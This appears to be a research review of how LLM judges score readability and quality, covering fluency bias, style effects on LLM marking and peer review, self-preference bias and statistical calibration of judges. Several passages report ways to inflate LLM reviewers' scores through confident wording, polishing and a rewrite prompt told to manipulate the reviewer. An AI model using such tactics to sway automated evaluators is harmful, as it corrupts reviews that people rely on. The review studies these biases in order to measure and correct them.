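After each answer, Guidroz and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in it on a five-point scale. Confidence was 0.24 points higher with the simplified texts. After each text, participants rated how easy it had been to answer the questions based on what they had understood, and this rating was also higher with the simplified texts, by 0.33 points.

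Confidence rose significantly in five of the six areas, including biology and literature/philosophy, where accuracy seems to have fallen, if it changed at all. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that increased confidence is not a good proxy for improved comprehension. The contrast arises partly because the experiment measured confidence much more precisely than accuracy, so it could have missed a small improvement in understanding. In the medical texts, the added confidence was at least partly justified.

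Smooth wording can also hide mistakes. The original abstract calls the lung disease "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often. The simplified version describes it as "becoming more common", which is a different claim. A reader would find the sentence easy to read and have no reason to doubt it.

Some evidence suggests that people also misjudge their reading speed. A formula called CARES was fitted to readers' judgments of which of two texts they had read more quickly. If those judgments were accurate, CARES should predict eye movements well. But its correlation with fixations per word is only 0.26 for sentences and 0.06 for paragraphs, well below that of word length alone. Gruteke Klein and colleagues suspect that this is because people's impressions of their own speed are inaccurate. The evidence is indirect, since the formula's nine text features may have captured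 those impressions badly. CARES also does better on another measure, first-pass gaze duration, with a correlation of 0.39.

These findings make reader ratings a weaker standard for evaluating LLM judges. The ratings of scientific summaries, for example, may partly reflect how easy the texts felt to read. An LLM judge could match such ratings closely and still give a high score to an abstract that newcomers misunderstand but feel confident they understood.

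## Which features of a text move a judge's score

In the 90 rationales that Belem and colleagues categorized, terminology was the most common reason people gave for how hard a text was. One rater, for example, thought words like "adherence" were too advanced for elementary school. Raters also cited background knowledge, such as a concept from undergraduate chemistry, which they associated with the higher levels. They mentioned examples and analogies far more often when explaining an elementary rating than when explaining other ratings. The other two categories were sentence structure and the amount of detail.

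These reasons are only a rough guide to what made the texts hard. Belem and colleagues based the categories on the instructions the raters received, so some raters may have named a feature because the instructions mentioned it.

Still, a judge that gave little weight to terminology would miss much of what readers complain about. In its surface fluency explanation, *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* claims that LLM judges "underweight the lexical and syntactic features that classical formulas penalise", meaning difficult words and complex sentences.

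### What different judges react to

Belem and colleagues looked at where their measures disagreed. Their LLM judges were more sensitive to specialized terms and sentence structure than smaller models trained to grade texts were. ReadMe++, one of those smaller models, was more sensitive to information density and connecting words.

The rating scale also affected which features moved the score, even though every version of the judge used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. When the model chose among three levels, it was more sensitive to equations, complex sentences and scientific terms such as "endergonicity". When it gave a score from 0 to 100, it marked texts down for numbers and names, including the opera title *The Barber of Seville*. This penalty could cause problems in technical writing. For a researcher, "Accuracy on ImageNet rises from 71.2 to 74.8 percent" is no harder to read than "Accuracy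 rises slightly" and is much more informative, but an abstract might score better with the second sentence.

Belem and colleagues don't report the size of these effects. Small effects would be hard to detect with the 0-to-100 judge because it gave most of the school science texts one of only three scores.

### Fluency and difficulty

Belem and colleagues also tested two Meta Rater models, each trained to score a single quality. The "readability" model scores clarity, coherence, vocabulary and sentence structure, and the "professionalism" model scores how much expertise a reader needs. The table compares them with the 0-to-100 judge, using Kendall's tau-b. A positive number means agreement with the human labels, which are assigned levels in some of the datasets.

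| Dataset | Clarity model | Expertise model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific summaries | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| CLEAR (school reading) | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Explanations by GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Explanations curated by people | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| School science | −0.09 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The clarity model ranks 21.0 on average among the 23 measures, below every formula and a simple word count. Belem and colleagues suspect that it gave nearly all the texts the same score because nearly all of them are clear, grammatical and coherent. That would explain the two zeros, since a constant score cannot rank texts.

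A textbook chapter on thermodynamics and a children's story can both be fluent, so fluency and difficulty seem to be separate properties. Edited prose probably varies too little in fluency for a fluency score to identify the hard texts.

The LLM judge's results are much closer to the expertise model's than to the clarity model's. If judges mainly rewarded fluency, they should have done badly on these texts, but they did best of all. This is fairly good evidence against the strongest version of the fluency explanation. A weaker version remains possible, because the dataset has too few clumsy texts to test whether a judge would prefer a smooth, difficult text to a clumsy, easy one.

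AI writing can be more fluent than human writing but use harder words. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared texts by language models with human-written counterparts. The models' texts had lower surprisal, meaning their words were easier to predict from context, but the words were also longer (5.25 characters on average, against 4.95) and less common in general use. Larger increases in word length tended to come with larger increases in reading time per word (a correlation of 0.59), though the reading times were predicted rather than measured. A judge that rewards predictable wording could therefore favor the AI version of a text, while one that penalizes long and rare words could favor the human version.

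Researchers sometimes treat fluency and readability as the same property. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, built a program that detects whether a person or a language model scored a set of texts. To capture the models' supposed preference for fluent text, they gave the program a readability index such as Coleman-Liau, which measures only word and sentence length. A fluent text can score badly on that index. Adding text features helped the program, which suggests that models' scores depend on these features differently from people's scores, but it doesn't show that fluency is the reason.

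### The reasons judges give

To find out more directly what a judge responds to, Cachola and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B give a reason with each score for the ten collections of scientific texts, then used a program to extract typical phrases from the reasons.

The model's reasons for scoring a text 1 out of 5 typically included phrases such as "expert background knowledge" and "highly technical". Its reasons for a 2 often referred to technical or specialized terms. Its reasons for a 4 referred to explanations for non-experts and clear context, and its reasons for a 5 to simple language and accessible concepts. Cachola and colleagues take this as support for their view that the model responds to deeper attributes than readability formulas do.

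That may be true, but the phrases are weak evidence for it. The model wrote each reason after the score, so the reason may only be a plausible justification. Several of the phrases also repeat the prompt's definitions of the scores, such as "expert background knowledge" for a 1. A model that restated the definition of the score it had just given would produce the same phrases, whatever had determined the score.

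The phrases that don't come from the prompt are more informative. They are about technical terms, explanations, context and simple language, and largely match the reasons people gave. None of the published phrases mentions grammar, smoothness or sentence length. This is only weak evidence against the fluency explanation, since a model can respond to a feature without mentioning it.

One example from Cachola and colleagues suggests that long sentences have little effect on the judge's score when most of the words are familiar. The judge gives 4 out of 5 to a children's summary about generating electricity with artificial leaves that move in the wind, while the Flesch-Kincaid formula puts it at grade 16.5, beyond the end of college. They attribute the high grade to long words such as "harvesting" and "electricity", but sentence length probably matters more. The three complete sentences they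 print average about 30 words, and cutting that to 15 would lower the grade by almost six. The prompt told the judge to assume an adult reader, so its score may be reasonable for adults but too generous for the children the summary was written for.

### Marks for student assignments

Regression avoids the problem of stated reasons by relating the scores to measured features of the texts. The most detailed recent example, *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), concerns marks for the quality of student work, not readability scores. It analyzed 608 psychology assignments from three UK universities. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked every assignment out of 100, and the researchers averaged the three marks, giving more weight to models that had made smaller errors on other assignments.

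They measured 33 features of each assignment, including vocabulary range, formula scores, sentence length, connectives, spelling errors and word count. Since many of these overlap, they reduced them to six components, each a weighted combination of features that tend to vary together. They then fitted the same equation twice, once to the human marks and once to the combined machine marks:

mark = constant + sum of (coefficient × component score) + adjustment for the university

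The equation explains 38.5 percent of the variance in the combined machine marks but only 11.1 percent in the human marks. Averaging the marks of three models inflates the first figure by removing some of their errors, but the figure for single models is still between 32.0 and 36.5 percent.

The equation explains 11.1 percent of the variance in human marks, but noise in those marks lowers this figure. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of between 0.47 and 0.93 for pairs of human markers on compulsory units of a UK psychology degree. If the lowest of these applied here, only 47 percent of the variance in human marks would reflect the work itself, and the equation would explain about 24 percent of that part (0.111 ÷ 0.47), which is still less than for any of the models. Some of the explained variance in both the models' marks and the human marks comes from the university and not the text.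 With the text components held constant, the models gave assignments from Manchester Metropolitan University about 7 marks fewer than those from Cambridge, and people gave them about 8 fewer.

Machine and human marks differ most clearly on a component for sentence complexity and readability, which has a coefficient of 0.34 for machine marks and 0.01 for human marks. The coefficients are in marks per unit of the component. Each of the 33 standardized features has a variance of 1, and this component explains 19.2 percent of their total variance, so its standard deviation is √(0.192 × 33), or about 2.5 units. An assignment that is one standard deviation higher on this component therefore gets about 0.34 × 2.5 = 0.9 more marks from the models. The table gives the same calculation for the three components that predict machine marks.

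| Component | Human marks | Machine marks |
|---|---|---|
| Length and information density | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Lexical richness | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.0 | 0.9 |

An effect of 0.9 marks out of 100 is small, though it counts for more than it would in human marking because the models use a narrower range of marks. It appears in each of the three models separately. The estimate of zero for human markers is much less certain. Its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.9 marks, so people may reward or penalize complex sentences about as much as the models reward them. Corsi and colleagues don't test whether the two coefficients differ, but they have published the marks and feature measurements needed to do so.

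The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the positive coefficient doesn't show whether essays with complex sentences got higher or lower marks. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, an earlier report from the same project, found that the models gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with more complex sentences, a wider range of words and more words that connect ideas. Its measure of sentence complexity includes average word length as well as sentence length, nesting, clauses and passives, so the higher marks for complex sentences may partly reflect longer words.

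Human marks also rise with length and lexical richness, so the University of Cambridge's press release, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, exaggerates the contrast with people when it summarizes this finding as "style over substance". The supplement to the October paper reports that human marks correlate reliably with five features: lexical sophistication, Flesch Reading Ease, the Dale-Chall score, grammar errors and spelling errors. Machine marks correlate with 20, always in the same direction as human marks. The models therefore seem mostly to exaggerate tendencies that human markers share, including some response to correct grammar and spelling. The pattern also depends on the university. Machine marks were more strongly related than human marks to 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but to only 14 at Nottingham.

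### Scores for research abstracts

ChatGPT seems to have a similar preference when it assesses research. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) took 99,277 journal articles from the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national research assessment. They had three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, score the quality of each article from its title and abstract, then correlated the article's average score with features of its abstract.

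Both the models and the experts tended to give higher quality scores to articles with longer sentences, but the tendency was stronger in the models. In clinical medicine, the correlation between words per sentence and quality score was 0.306 for the models and 0.150 for the experts. Across six health and life science fields, with 500 articles in each, the averages were 0.20 and 0.07. The models' scores also correlated more strongly than the experts' with longer words and higher Flesch-Kincaid grades. The paper's text and table give different figures for the correlation with Flesch-Kincaid grade in clinical medicine, but in both it is much stronger for the models than for the experts.

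The expert scores in this comparison are weak measures of expert opinion. The framework destroyed its scores for individual articles, so the "expert" scores in the 500-article samples are Thelwall's own estimates. In the larger dataset, each article has the average score of the department that submitted it. Noise in these scores pulls their correlations toward zero, but only extreme noise could explain the whole gap. If expert opinion depended on sentence length as much as the models' scores did, the reliability of the expert scores would have to be only about 0.12, which is (0.07 ÷ 0.20)². Even the scores of two ICLR reviewers of the same paper correlate at 0.18.

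A paper's topic could also explain part of the link between an abstract's style and its score. Kousha and Thelwall cite a study of tourism research in which ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to papers with complex statistical methods and lower scores to surveys. Describing a complex method may take longer words and sentences, so the scores could reflect the method rather than the style. Kousha and Thelwall state that they did not test cause and effect.

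### Underweighted compared with what?

Most readability formulas use only word and sentence length, so an LLM judge that also considers explanations or required knowledge almost has to give those two features less weight than the formulas do. This is a fault only if the two features affect readers more than they affect the judge's score.

There is little sign that model judges neglect lexical and syntactic features. The judges in Belem and colleagues' study reacted to specialized terms and sentence structure. In the eye-tracking study by Gruteke Klein and colleagues, judges' scores had more in common with the Flesch-Kincaid grade than with reading ease as measured by eye movements, so if anything those judges gave too much weight to whatever their scores shared with the formula. When models mark student work, their marks depend on lexical and syntactic features more than human marks do.

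The claim that LLM judges underweight lexical and syntactic features doesn't hold in general. It could still be true of the six models that scored NeurIPS abstracts, since nobody has compared their scores with readers' ratings of the same abstracts.

The studies of marking suggest a different problem. A model may detect complex language and count it in the text's favor. If some of this preference carried over from quality to readability, a judge would score difficult abstracts too high, just as it would if it had overlooked the difficulty. Asking the judge to rate readability may be enough to prevent this. The six NeurIPS judges rate the most cited papers as easier to read than the least cited, and the abstracts of the most cited papers have sentences 1.24 words shorter on average. In the ChatGPT study, by contrast, longer sentences go with better quality scores. However, the two studies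 use different models and texts, and highly cited papers differ from others in many ways besides sentence length.

A fairer test would fit one equation to readers' ratings and another to a judge's scores for the same texts, as Corsi and colleagues did for marks. If word length had a clearly smaller coefficient for the judge than for readers, on a common scale, the judge would be underweighting it. The 60 rated summaries of scientific papers are too few for this. CLEAR is large enough, but its school texts contain little of the terminology that matters in a technical abstract. Even with many rated abstracts, a regression could confuse style with subject, because texts on difficult topics tend to use long words. Researchers have to change a text's wording without changing its content to separate the two.

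## Experiments that change the style and keep the content

An experimenter can test whether wording affects a judge's score by rewriting a passage without changing what it says. If the score changes by more than it does between two runs on the same text, the wording must be the cause.

A full test of the surface fluency explanation would need four versions of each passage, combining smooth or rough wording with defined or undefined technical terms. Here is an example with imaginary scores from 1 to 5, where 5 is the easiest to read. The KV cache is the memory where a language model keeps its intermediate results for earlier words.

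| Version | Text | Readers | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, defined | We prune the KV cache, the model's store of notes on earlier words, to save memory. | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Smooth, undefined | We prune the KV cache to save memory. | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Rough, defined | For saving of memory, it is KV cache, store of model's notes on the earlier words, that we are pruning. | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Rough, undefined | For saving of memory, it is KV cache that we are pruning. | 2.0 | 2.6 |

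Two averages show how much each change is worth:

effect of fluency = average of (smooth score − rough score), with the term defined in both versions or in neither

effect of a definition = average of (defined score − undefined score), with smooth wording in both versions or in neither

Fluent wording adds 0.6 points to these readers' scores, and a definition adds 1.6. The judge adds 1.5 points for fluency and only 0.4 for a definition, so it rates the fluent version without a definition above the clumsy version with one, while readers do the opposite. Some reward for fluency is reasonable because clumsy sentences are harder to read, but we need the readers' scores to tell whether 1.5 points is too much.

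No one appears to have published results from this test. In most existing experiments, judges rate general quality rather than readability, and few of these experiments include human ratings of the same versions.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test needs both edits that preserve the measured quality and edits that alter it. A judge should keep its verdict after the first kind and change it after the second. A judge that gave every text a 3 would meet only the first condition. In the paper's experiment, seven judges decided whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. With cut-offs chosen so that harmless edits rarely changed a verdict, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have made a difference. A readability judge could also be this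 steady under harmless edits and still miss an undefined term.

### Polished text against more accurate text

The classic experiment on style and substance is by Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, some with false statements and some with language mistakes, and edited the answers by hand where necessary. Judges and people then compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A gap between two ratings implies how often the higher-rated answer should win, counting a tie as half a win:

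expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

As a judge, GPT-4 gave answers with several major factual errors an Elo rating of 861 and correct but ungrammatical answers a rating of 771, which implies that the inaccurate answers would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons. Experts preferred the correct answers, rating them 1108 and the inaccurate ones 892, which implies that the correct answers would win about 78 percent. Crowd workers rated the two almost equally, with 1025 for the inaccurate answers and 1015 for the correct ones.

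This experiment measured general quality, since the prompt asked about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. A readability judge could reasonably have preferred the grammatical answer, because a false sentence can be easy to read. The result shows that good grammar could outweigh accuracy in an overall verdict, at least for a judge from 2023.

More recent judges still have preferences about style. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. On 30 of these pairs, four of the models chose the markdown version 73 to 97 percent of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57 percent of the time on average. With so few pairs, the annotators could easily have had no preference. The test again concerned general quality, and formatting is only one part of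 style.

The fifth model, GPT-4o, chose markdown 53 percent of the time, about as often as people did. It is the oldest of the five, so newer judges do not necessarily have weaker style preferences.

Better prompting may help more. Soumik asked the models to score five criteria, reason step by step and judge each pair of answers in both orders. With these instructions, agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, a standard benchmark, rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the votes may also depend on style. Chen and colleagues found that a program using only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 67.4 percent of MT-Bench's human votes, compared with about half for guessing. A judge can therefore agree more with human votes partly by favoring the same styles as the voters.

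*PaperAnchor* (2026) instead changed the content of papers and kept the style. It gave each of 60 papers five numbers that contradicted the rest of the paper, then had language models review them. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers. About one in ten reviews of the unaltered papers did so by coincidence. Yet the scores fell only slightly. Quoting a number doesn't prove that the model recognized it as wrong, but according to *PaperAnchor*, the score does not reflect even the errors that the review points out. If readability judges behave the same way, a list of the terms a text fails to define could be more useful than a score.

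### Probable text and a model's own text

One possible reason for a preference for fluent text is that a language model finds it familiar. Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity, which is another way of expressing average surprisal:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits)

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with experts' ratings. It used perplexity to measure how predictable the summaries were. A perplexity of 8 means that the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among eight equally likely words. The summaries GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.3, and those it rated 2 had an average of 8.2. For the experts' ratings, the averages were 6.4 and 6.8. GPT-4's ratings therefore depended more than the experts' on predictability,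 or on something that goes with it. The researchers did not rewrite any summaries, and the ratings were for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, not readability.

Later work suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, sometimes in different languages. The difference in perplexity between the two answers correlated with the judges' preference at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so it accounts for about 9 to 16 percent of the variation. Even at the same difference in perplexity, a judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

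Judges also tend to favor text they wrote. Such text may deserve a high score, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared each judge's scores with independent "gold" judgments of the same answers. The judges still scored their own answers higher than the gold judgments did, although larger models did so less. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether familiarity explains this by looking only at the quarter of texts most predictable to each judge. For these texts, the favoritism ratio was 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on health questions, where 1 means no favoritism. Familiarity could explain nearly all of the favoritism on the health questions but not on the programming tasks. Both studies measured general quality or correctness.

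Models' preference for their own writing is unlikely to explain why the judged readability of NeurIPS abstracts rose after 2022. The six judges were fairly small open models, and most authors who used AI help probably used ChatGPT or another commercial chatbot. A preference for a style that many language models share could still have contributed to the rise.

### Research papers before and after rewriting

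*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled experiment on technical writing. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 submissions to ICLR 2026 in several styles, with instructions to preserve the content, length and structure. One version resembled the writing of native English speakers and another that of non-native speakers. Both were grammatical, but the native version had a wider vocabulary. In an example from the researchers' own introduction, one version describes a task as "no straightforward matter" and the other as "difficult". A third version sounded confident and a fourth sounded cautious. Six language models then reviewed every version separately and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10.

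The first two columns of figures below are ratios. In the first, 1.3 means that the native version got the higher rating 1.3 times as often as the non-native one, leaving out ties.

| Reviewer | Native vs. non-native | Confident vs. cautious | Average rating, confident / cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.7 / 4.5 |
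| Gemma 3 27B | 1.2 | 6.0 | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 1.1 | 3.7 | 8.0 / 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 6.1 / 5.3 |

Native-sounding wording made no significant difference for any reviewer, but confident wording did for all six. At an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0 percent of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8 percent only in the cautious one.

The reviewers seem to have penalized caution more than they rewarded confidence. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges, such as "may" or "appears", per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the original papers. All six reviewers rated these versions below the originals, while only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above the originals. Hedging also arguably changes a paper's content. Writing that a method "may improve" accuracy claims less than writing that it "improves"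 accuracy, and a human reviewer might reasonably lower the rating too.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues crossed the two changes on a smaller set of 126 papers, much as the four-version test would cross fluency with definitions. In these reviews, sounding sure mattered more than a rich vocabulary. All six reviewers favored the non-native, confident version over the native, cautious one, and the preference was significant for four of them.

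Another part of the experiment bears more directly on readability than these ratings of overall quality. The researchers told three of the reviewers to "place substantial weight on the linguistic style and overall presentation". The ratio in favor of the native version then rose to 6.8 for GPT-5.5, 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models could evidently detect the difference in wording, but it had little effect on their ratings of overall quality. A readability judge might well respond as these three reviewers did, because a readability prompt is directly about the language.

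If so, it would disagree with the formulas in the same direction as the judges of NeurIPS abstracts. Gunning's Fog Index rates the native versions slightly harder (17.4) than the non-native ones (16.8). Nobody asked readers which version they found easier. Many researchers read English as a second language, and they might prefer "difficult" to "no straightforward matter".

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) let a language model polish human-authored papers more freely. It rewrote them paragraph by paragraph while keeping the reported results. After it had polished 40 percent of the text, the average review score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10.

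*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports a larger average increase of 0.45 points on the same scale, across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewers. But it didn't test style alone, because the rewriting model saw the AI review of the original paper and could respond to specific criticisms, and one of the four prompts told it to try to manipulate the reviewer. Some rewrites also added interpretations that the papers' experiments did not support. The rewritten papers contained more hedges and more words of emphasis, such as "robust". Extra hedges lowered ratings in the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, so something else in the rewrites presumably outweighed their effect.

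In *Review Arcade* (2026), superficial automated edits raised the overall score of 36 percent of papers. Some scores would have risen without any edits, because reviews vary from run to run. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had the same models review the same papers ten times, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for four of the models and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Polished papers may deserve their higher scores, since polishing can make a paper better. According to the position paper on peer review, AI can improve a manuscript's readability and grammar. Human experts can have similar preferences to the models. The researchers in Miletić and Falk's study tended to find polished passages clearer, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from 2020 that human reviewers rated abstracts lower when the English sounded non-native, even though the scientific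 content was identical. Testing whether language models reward polish more than people do would require both to assess the same papers before and after editing. *Review Arcade* calls for a study in which human reviewers do this.

Even that would not isolate fluency, because polishing changes several things at once. Lin and colleagues found longer words and simpler sentence structure after polishing, including in abstracts by English-speaking authors. A judge that preferred the polished versions might be responding to the simpler sentences.

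### AI-written text that the formulas rate as harder

A preference for AI-written text would matter most where readability formulas rate that text as harder. *Not too long do read* shows how large the difference can be. Five language models summarized 35,621 biomedical abstracts, usually in a sentence or two, and the study compared these with researchers' summaries. The researchers' summaries averaged a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 15.3, while Gemma 3's averaged 19.2 and gpt-oss's averaged 23.8.

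Long sentences explain more of the difference in grade level than jargon does, at least for these two models, although the study suggests that the models rely too heavily on jargon. Gemma 3's sentences averaged 28.3 words and the researchers' averaged 22.2. Multiplying the difference in length by the formula's coefficient of 0.39 gives 2.4 grades of the 3.9-grade gap. For gpt-oss, which averaged 37.9 words per sentence, the same calculation gives 6.1 of 8.5 grades. Longer words account for the rest, and they may or may not be jargon.

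No judge scored these summaries for readability, so it is unknown whether one would rate the AI versions higher. Long sentences seemed to have little effect on the judgments in earlier comparisons, so a judge's scores might not match the formulas'.

The nearest evidence comes from whole papers. Li and colleagues had a system of language models write 100 papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ones. Three language models reviewed both sets and rated the AI papers higher on average, by 0.14 to 0.33 points out of 10, even though the AI papers had higher Flesch-Kincaid grades. The AI papers had shorter sentences, so their higher grades must come from longer words.

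But the reviewers were judging general quality, and the papers differed in content as well as style. The AI papers contained predicted results, because running the experiments would have cost too much. People with graduate training in computer science preferred the human paper in 17 comparisons and the AI paper in 10, with three ties. This suggests that people don't share the models' preference, but the split could be chance. Li and colleagues also chose the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead, where a model's rating is most likely to be wrong.

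### Inserted jargon and missing definitions

The other half of the four-version test, making a text harder to read without making it less fluent, has received even less attention. No published study seems to have added jargon, undefined acronyms or long sentences to technical prose and checked whether a judge's readability score fell.

*German4All* (2025), a collection of German texts paraphrased at different levels of complexity, comes closest to changing the style while keeping the content. Its developers tested a language-model judge on correct and faulty paraphrases. The judge's complexity ratings correlated significantly with the changes in complexity that people made when correcting the texts. The judge can therefore detect some differences in difficulty between versions of a text, but the test doesn't show which features it responded to.

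A judge may not notice a missing definition, because a language model has usually seen the term before and has to infer that a newcomer would be lost. *JRE-L* (2025), which presents a system that writes science journalism, first tried asking a language model directly how readable an article was. It found the answers unsatisfactory and suggests that people and models may perceive difficulty differently. The system instead had a smaller model play the reader, taking notes and copying out the article's explanations of key terms. An editor model then used the notes to find weak points. But when the article contained no explanation, the small model supplied its own, which could hide the gap from the editor.

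The formulas don't protect against this error, because they can also rate short technical terms as easy. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) gives the example of "ptosis" (a drooping eyelid).

A prompt could tell the judge to lower the score for undefined terms, but models don't always follow such criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept health conversations the same and reversed the meaning of the grading criterion, which should have reversed every verdict. Gemma's verdicts reversed in only 16.8 percent of cases, and Llama's in only 32.2 percent. A small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain such low figures.

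A judge can also be asked for separate scores. Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 judged accuracy better when it rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. A readability judge could likewise give one score for fluency and another for how much prior knowledge a reader needs. The prompt needs careful wording, because a description of fluency can be close to how many people would describe readability. For example, the fluency prompt in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) asks whether a response is easy to read as text, meaning grammatical, coherent and natural.

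Experimenters may also need to ask for the two scores in separate calls. When Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate a summary's coherence and factual consistency in one answer, the two ratings correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human raters. GPT-4's first rating had apparently determined its second.

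## How to calibrate a judge against human readers

Calibrating a judge means measuring its errors against human data from the intended setting and correcting for them. No one appears to have published a full calibration of a readability judge for technical abstracts. But researchers who use language models to grade chatbot answers face the same problem, and several groups published calibration methods in 2025 and 2026. Most of these should work for readability with little change.

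### Readers, ratings and texts

The first step is to decide who the intended readers are, because the human ratings need to come from them. A conference might want every abstract to be clear to its own reviewers, or to students from neighboring fields. These two groups will disagree about undefined terms, so a correction based on one group's ratings would be wrong for the other. The judge's prompt should describe the same readers.

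The next choice is what to measure, because a correction can only bring the judge closer to the human standard it uses. If people rated how easy an abstract felt, the corrected score estimates that feeling, which may not match how well they understood the abstract. In Google's experiment, readers' confidence rose even in areas where their accuracy apparently did not. Comprehension questions would be a better standard for a rule meant to help newcomers, but writing good ones for hundreds of abstracts takes a lot of work. A conference could collect ratings for all the sampled abstracts and test comprehension on some of them, to see whether the two are correlated.

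The texts that people label should be a random sample of those the judge will score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends human labels for at least 30 texts in each group being compared, such as each year, and treats 15 as the minimum.

Dividing the texts into groups and sampling at random within each often helps. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated this with GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, which they grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checked answers, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points if every group got the same number of checks, and by 2.46 if larger groups got proportionally more. A conference could group abstracts by subfield and year. It could also collect extra ratings for a small group whose errors matter in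 their own right, such as abstracts with signs of AI polishing, provided it weights that group by its share of all abstracts when computing the overall average. Regressing the judge's errors on text features can suggest other groups to check.

### How many abstracts are unreadable?

In this invented example, 10 percent of a conference's abstracts are unreadable by its readers' standard. A judge catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 20 percent of the readable ones. For 1,000 abstracts, the counts are:

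| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Readable | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the readers on 80 percent of the abstracts. It flags 26 percent of them as unreadable, but fewer than a third of those (80 of 260) are unreadable. The false alarms outnumber the correct flags because there are nine times as many readable abstracts as unreadable ones.

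The true share can still be recovered from the judge's two error rates. The flagged share is a mixture:

flagged share = catch rate × true share + false alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the corrected share of unreadable abstracts is (0.26 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10, which matches the true share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. It corrects the share but not the individual verdicts, so an editor who returned every flagged abstract would still return 180 readable ones.

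In practice, nobody knows the two rates in advance, and estimating them takes human labels. Suppose readers label 200 random abstracts and find 20 of them unreadable, and the judge scores another 2,000. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as:

variance = [f(1 − f) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × a(1 − a) ÷ m₀ + t² × c(1 − c) ÷ m₁] ÷ (c − a)²

In this formula, f is the flagged share, t the corrected share, a the false alarm rate and c the catch rate. The judge scored n abstracts, and readers labeled m₀ as readable and m₁ as unreadable. With the numbers above, the standard error of the corrected share is 5 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 20 percent, leaving out some small-sample adjustments. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate. With 180 readable abstracts, a typical error in that rate is 3 points, which shifts the corrected share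 by 4.5 points.

The conference would do better to ignore the judge and use only the 200 human labels, which also give an estimate of 10 percent, with an interval from about 6 to 14 percent. According to a formula from Choi and colleagues, reaching the same precision with this judge and this correction would take about five times as many human labels. That is true even if the conference could choose the best mix of readable and unreadable abstracts and the judge could score an unlimited number.

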